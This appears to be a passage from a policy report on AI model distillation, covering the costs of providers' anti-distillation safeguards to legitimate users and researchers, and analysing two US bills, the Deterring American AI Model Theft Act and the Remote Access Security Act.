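Both were writing in the spring, before the new safeguards, and focused on punishment. A company can also discourage distillation by making it less rewarding. If a laboratory spends $1 million on accounts and gets a tenth as much of Claude's reasoning as before, each token costs it ten times as much. At the upper end of Anthropic's range, each token would cost a hundred times as much. At some point the laboratory would do better to pay experts for training examples or generate its own. Charging for blocked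 requests also raises the cost of distillation.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun to happen. According to the anonymous account of Z.ai's delayed flagship, safeguards contributed to the delay along with computing restrictions. Similar reporting said that safeguards were also slowing Moonshot. The timing is plausible, because Anthropic introduced some of its new protections at the end of August and Z.ai missed its planned release in November. But the reports rest on unnamed sources, and a delay doesn't show that the lab has given up distilling.

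Khawam is right that a laboratory loses little from a failed attempt beyond some accounts and the money spent on queries. It can keep trying, and a single new method might restore its supply of model outputs for a while. Anthropic has to keep finding and closing gaps in its defences, whereas the threat of a serious penalty could discourage a laboratory from looking for them. Still, the limited evidence available by late November favours the companies' defences. The safeguards had reportedly affected laboratories, while the government had not yet penalised any of them for distillation.

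### What the defences cost honest users

Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation. Even two trillion would be five times Nathan Lambert's highest estimate for the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. Much of the rejected traffic may have come from resellers' ordinary customers, since banning a reseller's account cuts off everyone who uses it. The prospect of lost revenue might lead a company with less money or weaker principles to search less thoroughly for distillation.

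The companies' defences also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, which could still mean almost 10,000 mistakes in every ten million. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so customers may be charged for harmless requests that were blocked by mistake. Clubic also reports that several developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions on Claude's reasoning.

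Researchers have particular reason to worry about safeguards they cannot see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it passed suspected distillation requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user each time. Fable still answered requests related to developing frontier language models, but Anthropic secretly made those answers less useful. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and believes it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

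After complaints, Anthropic apologised on 11 June for making "the wrong trade-off" and said it would make these safeguards visible too. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026) describes them as measures against distillation, but Anthropic's own documentation treated the two separately. The episode is still a warning for designers of anti-distillation defences. Secretly worsening answers would be an attractive way to spoil a distiller's training data, but a researcher caught by mistake could publish false conclusions about what the model can do.

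Hiding a model's reasoning from distillers also makes it harder for outsiders to study that reasoning. A scientist who wants to know why Claude gave a certain answer gets only a summary, and cannot check whether the summary leaves out a mistake or a doubtful assumption. Developers could give trusted researchers special access, but they would have to decide whom to trust, and distillers have exploited research accounts.

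Detection also requires companies to examine what customers write. Anthropic reported in October that someone had routed questions meant for Moonshot's Kimi models to Claude, including one linked to the Chinese army about analysing closed-circuit television. Anthropic probably learned this partly from the prompts. Few people will object to screening those prompts, but the same systems screen everyone else's too.

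Sharing between companies would add to the risk. CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users and keep any NSA programme under existing oversight, but a company often cannot tell which users are legitimate until it investigates. A university department might pay for fifty accounts with one card, and its students might all send similar prompts the night before an assignment is due. If one provider mistook them for a distillation network and shared the evidence, the students could lose access to several models.

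## Two bills in Congress

The US government had apparently not penalised any distillers by late 2026, but two bills in Congress could make penalties more likely. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would require officials to investigate who is distilling American models and decide whether to punish them. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would let BIS require licences for using American technology over the internet, as well as for exporting it. Neither bill had become law by early December.

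### Which department would lead

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill was Congress's first significant step to address distillation. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

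Accounts of the bill differ over whether the State Department or Commerce would lead, because the text has changed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the version Huizenga introduced, would have the secretary of state run the investigation, publish a list of offenders and carry out any sanctions, while Commerce would consult companies and report to Congress. In June he offered it again as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation act. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gives the investigation and the list to Commerce but is otherwise almost identical.

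The committee's version seems to differ from both. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for it, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), says that "federal agencies" would identify offenders and Commerce would pass threat information to American developers. Both departments would report on how well the government's efforts were working.

The choice of department could affect the outcome. Commerce runs the export controls, but it has also held back the listing of DeepSeek.

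### What would count as an attack

The bill uses the term "model extraction attack" for unauthorised distillation. In the June text, this means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The model must have an American owner who keeps its weights private. At least one of these must also be true:

- The querying gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
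- Whoever sends the queries uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- The querying breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to develop another model.

The word "improve" probably covers a lab that uses Claude to grade its student model's work. The definition also avoids the dispute over whether a model's answers are trade secrets or copyrighted works, because the owner needs only contractual rights over access to the model.

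Under the bill, a customer that breaks the terms commits an attack even if it uses its own name. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary openly bought answers from OpenAI and trained Qwen on them, prosecutors would struggle to charge fraud, but the bill would still apply. The bill also sets no minimum size for an attack. If the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers broke OpenAI's terms when they collected about 5,000 answers from o1, they would count as attackers, as would a company that collected millions. The administration is more lenient and treats small-scale distillation as normal.

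The bill focuses on China and Russia, but it also covers any other foreign person who carries out an attack. It would apply to a French start-up that trained a chatbot on Claude's answers, but not to an American start-up that did the same. Chinese critics complain about this double standard, which the bill would write into law.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from the circumstances, such as coordination between accounts, a focus on particular skills, or timing that matches the development of another model. Anthropic relied on similar signs in February. Without this provision, officials could prove few cases, because a lab in Beijing is unlikely to hand over its training records.

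The definition would not cover another Chinese laboratory that distils from MiniMax's published model, because that is not a closed American one.

### What officials would have to do

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to determine which foreign parties had carried out attacks or supplied the accounts for them. They would also have to estimate the number of attempted attacks over two years, assess the harm from successful ones, and say whether foreign government agencies had helped. Congress would receive the findings within another 30 days and updates each year for three years. An official assessment of the harm would be useful if it included evidence about the models, which the September advisory lacked.

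Most of the bill tells officials to use powers they already have.

| Provision | Present power | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Agencies can already investigate, and three published findings in September. | A deadline and reports to Congress |
| AI Model Extraction Attackers List | Agencies can already name companies, as they did in September. | A standing public list, with no penalty of its own |
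| Vote on Entity List additions | BIS and its partner agencies can already list a company for distillation. | A duty to decide within 210 days |
| Blocking sanctions | The president can already impose them after declaring a national emergency. | Specific authority to use them against distillers |

The Entity List vote could lead to penalties soonest, but read literally, the June text requires a vote only on parties that carry out or assist attacks after officials finish the first assessment. If officials took the full 180 days, the committee would have just 30 days of new conduct to consider before its deadline. The committee would not have to vote on DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax for the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, though it could still list them under its existing powers. The sponsors may have chosen this wording to give laboratories a last chance to stop.

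The bill also would not solve the problem that kept DeepSeek off the list, because it requires the committee to decide whether to list a company but does not require Commerce to publish that decision.

Resellers are covered less well than laboratories. The committee would have to vote on foreign resellers that supplied accounts for new attacks, but the public list includes only those who "conducted or directed" attacks. The definition of a reseller also covers only foreign companies that help customers get around "location restrictions". Anthropic refuses customers based on their ownership as well as their location, so a company that sold Claude to a Chinese-owned business in Singapore might fall outside the definition.

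The sanctions provision is broader because it covers past attacks as well as new ones. The president "may" block offenders under IEEPA, but the provision does not specify whether he must first declare an emergency, as IEEPA normally requires. The Congressional Budget Office counts the provision as an expansion of his authority, but the expansion is small if he must still declare an emergency. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials would probably still apply.

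The bill would punish some distillation, but China could still use distillation to get around chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would close this loophole and make perpetrators eligible for the Entity List, but they are already eligible. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities", cost $35 million through 2031, and add work equivalent to five full-time employees.

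The main benefit would be that officials could no longer put off a decision indefinitely. Developers would also get a confidential way to send evidence to Commerce, though the June text does not settle whether antitrust law lets them share it with one another.

### Renting chips under the Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may regulate, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers, but it would not ban anything by itself.

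The U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to gain access, from another location, to an item subject to American export law. The commerce secretary must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

Suppose Moonshot, in Beijing, rents 500 Nvidia H200s in a Malaysian data centre. The chips are subject to American export law, and Moonshot is a foreign company using them over the internet from another country. Once the secretary made his determination, BIS could require a licence for the rental itself.

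BIS's November rule on overseas data centres would probably not cover this rental if Moonshot were the only restricted customer, because 500 H200s are below the rule's threshold. The bill has no threshold, though BIS could set one. The bill would also let BIS regulate chips that reached Malaysia years ago without having to argue that a change of customer is a "transfer". If Moonshot rented the chips in Virginia, the November rule would not apply, but BIS could still require a licence under the bill.

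### Querying an American model

CNAS says the bill would cover access to a model through an API. On that reading, it would cover Moonshot sending prompts to Claude on a server in Virginia. Whether CNAS is right depends on what the "item" is.

The most obvious item the bill could cover is the model. BIS has no export classification for frontier models, but the bill does not require one. It only requires the item to be subject to American export law, which covers most software and technology located in the United States, including much that needs no licence for most destinations. Lawyers still dispute whether a model counts as "technology", but Claude cannot run without software, which is clearly an item.

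A provider could reply that a customer who receives only text has not had access to the model or its software. That argument is strong under present law, where the test is whether someone received the item. It is weaker under the bill, because the secretary considers the risk from "use of the item", and a person who prompts Claude is using it in the ordinary sense. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* also reads the bill as covering software sold as an online service, which is close to how Anthropic sells Claude.

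BIS could instead argue that Moonshot had remote access to the chips that run Claude. This seems less convincing, because Moonshot cannot choose what program the chips run. The argument would also imply that a person in Berlin whose film recommendations come from an Nvidia chip has remote access to that chip. The secretary could exclude such cases by finding that they pose no serious risk, but the argument would still stretch the meaning of "access".

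CNAS is therefore probably right that the bill would give BIS power over model queries, even without a classification for models. But the bill would make no query unlawful until BIS wrote a rule requiring a licence, for example for remote access to frontier models by companies headquartered in China. BIS could also extend Entity List restrictions to remote access, which would remove most of the doubt about whether an American provider may answer a listed laboratory's prompts.

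The definition covers any foreign person, so the power would extend beyond China. It would have given Lutnick a much firmer basis for his June order on Fable and Mythos, including as applied to a Canadian using Claude from a hotel in Chicago, since she and the server would be in different places. The House text requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules and their economic effects, but not to get their approval.

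### What the bill implies about present law

The bill's supporters disagree about the size of the gap in current law. When Senator Dave McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, he said BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote use of chips to train AI models, according to MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount*. His office's announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), said more cautiously that the existing statute did not "explicitly address" remote access.

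Baker McKenzie notes that BIS has not broadly regulated remote access, but that in 2025 it warned companies they could need a licence to provide access to advanced chips for AI training that might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS had therefore claimed some power over particular uses before it issued the November rule.

A data-centre operator challenging the November rule could still quote McCormick's statement against the government in court, and so could a customer challenging another order like Lutnick's. Judges usually give little weight to what a legislator says about a law years after it passed. They might give more weight to what Congress enacts next, especially if it grants power over rented chips and leaves out models.

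### Industry objections

The best-documented industry objections concern chip measures also before Congress, not these two bills. One measure would require tracking the location of chips, which Nvidia and other members of an industry group argued was untested and might be technically infeasible. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud customers to use its own tracking software.

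Cloud providers might face civil penalties under the Remote Access Security Act over customers they should have recognised but did not, because the bill's definition includes "negligent" access. The bill does not lower the standard for criminal liability. It also leaves BIS to decide which items and customers to cover, so companies cannot yet tell how much checking they would have to do.

The Model Theft Act would put fewer direct burdens on American companies. If the president imposed sanctions, they would have to block the property of sanctioned parties and refuse transactions with them. The Congressional Budget Office expects this to cost companies far less than $214 million a year, the level at which it treats a burden on private companies as significant.

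### Where the bills stand

The full House had apparently not voted on the Model Theft Act as a separate bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. The Senate Banking Committee has both the House's Remote Access Security Act and the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which McCormick introduced with the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. In late November, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still described the House bill as having passed only the House.

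Both bills could become law faster as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In early December Eastland reported that negotiators had agreed to add three other measures to it: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. She did not mention the Model Theft Act or the Remote Access Security Act, though the final text was not yet public.

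The AI Overwatch Act overlaps with the Remote Access Security Act because it includes language, backed by McCormick, that aims to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a revised version that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, whereas Eastland reports a ban on sales for at least 18 months. Neither account mentions access to models. If Congress enacts only this language, it will address Moonshot's use of rented chips but not its prompting of Claude.

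Bills that have not passed will lapse when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control the committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills had strong bipartisan support, so they could still pass under the new majority, but their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A newer bipartisan bill would have federal officials write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

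### The user behind the account

Neither the Model Theft Act nor the Remote Access Security Act would require an American provider to verify who is using its model. Suppose a reseller in Hong Kong opens 500 Claude accounts under false names and sells access to Moonshot. The Model Theft Act would let officials punish both companies once someone had linked the reseller to Moonshot. The Remote Access Security Act could make Moonshot's queries unlawful without a licence, but Anthropic would see only the reseller's accounts, so it would not know that it needed a licence.

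The investigation that the Model Theft Act requires might uncover some of these connections, particularly if intelligence agencies contributed. Officials would still depend on companies to volunteer information, and they would often name a reseller only after it had delivered the answers. The risk of a negligence penalty might lead providers to check customers more carefully, but the Remote Access Security Act does not specify which checks would be enough.

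Employees of resellers could report information that the providers cannot see. An employee of the Hong Kong reseller, for example, might know which laboratory bought its accounts. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved together with the Model Theft Act, would pay whistleblowers who report export-control violations to BIS, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. But the employee could expect a reward only if selling that access violated export controls, and BIS would probably need the Remote Access Security Act to make sure that it did.
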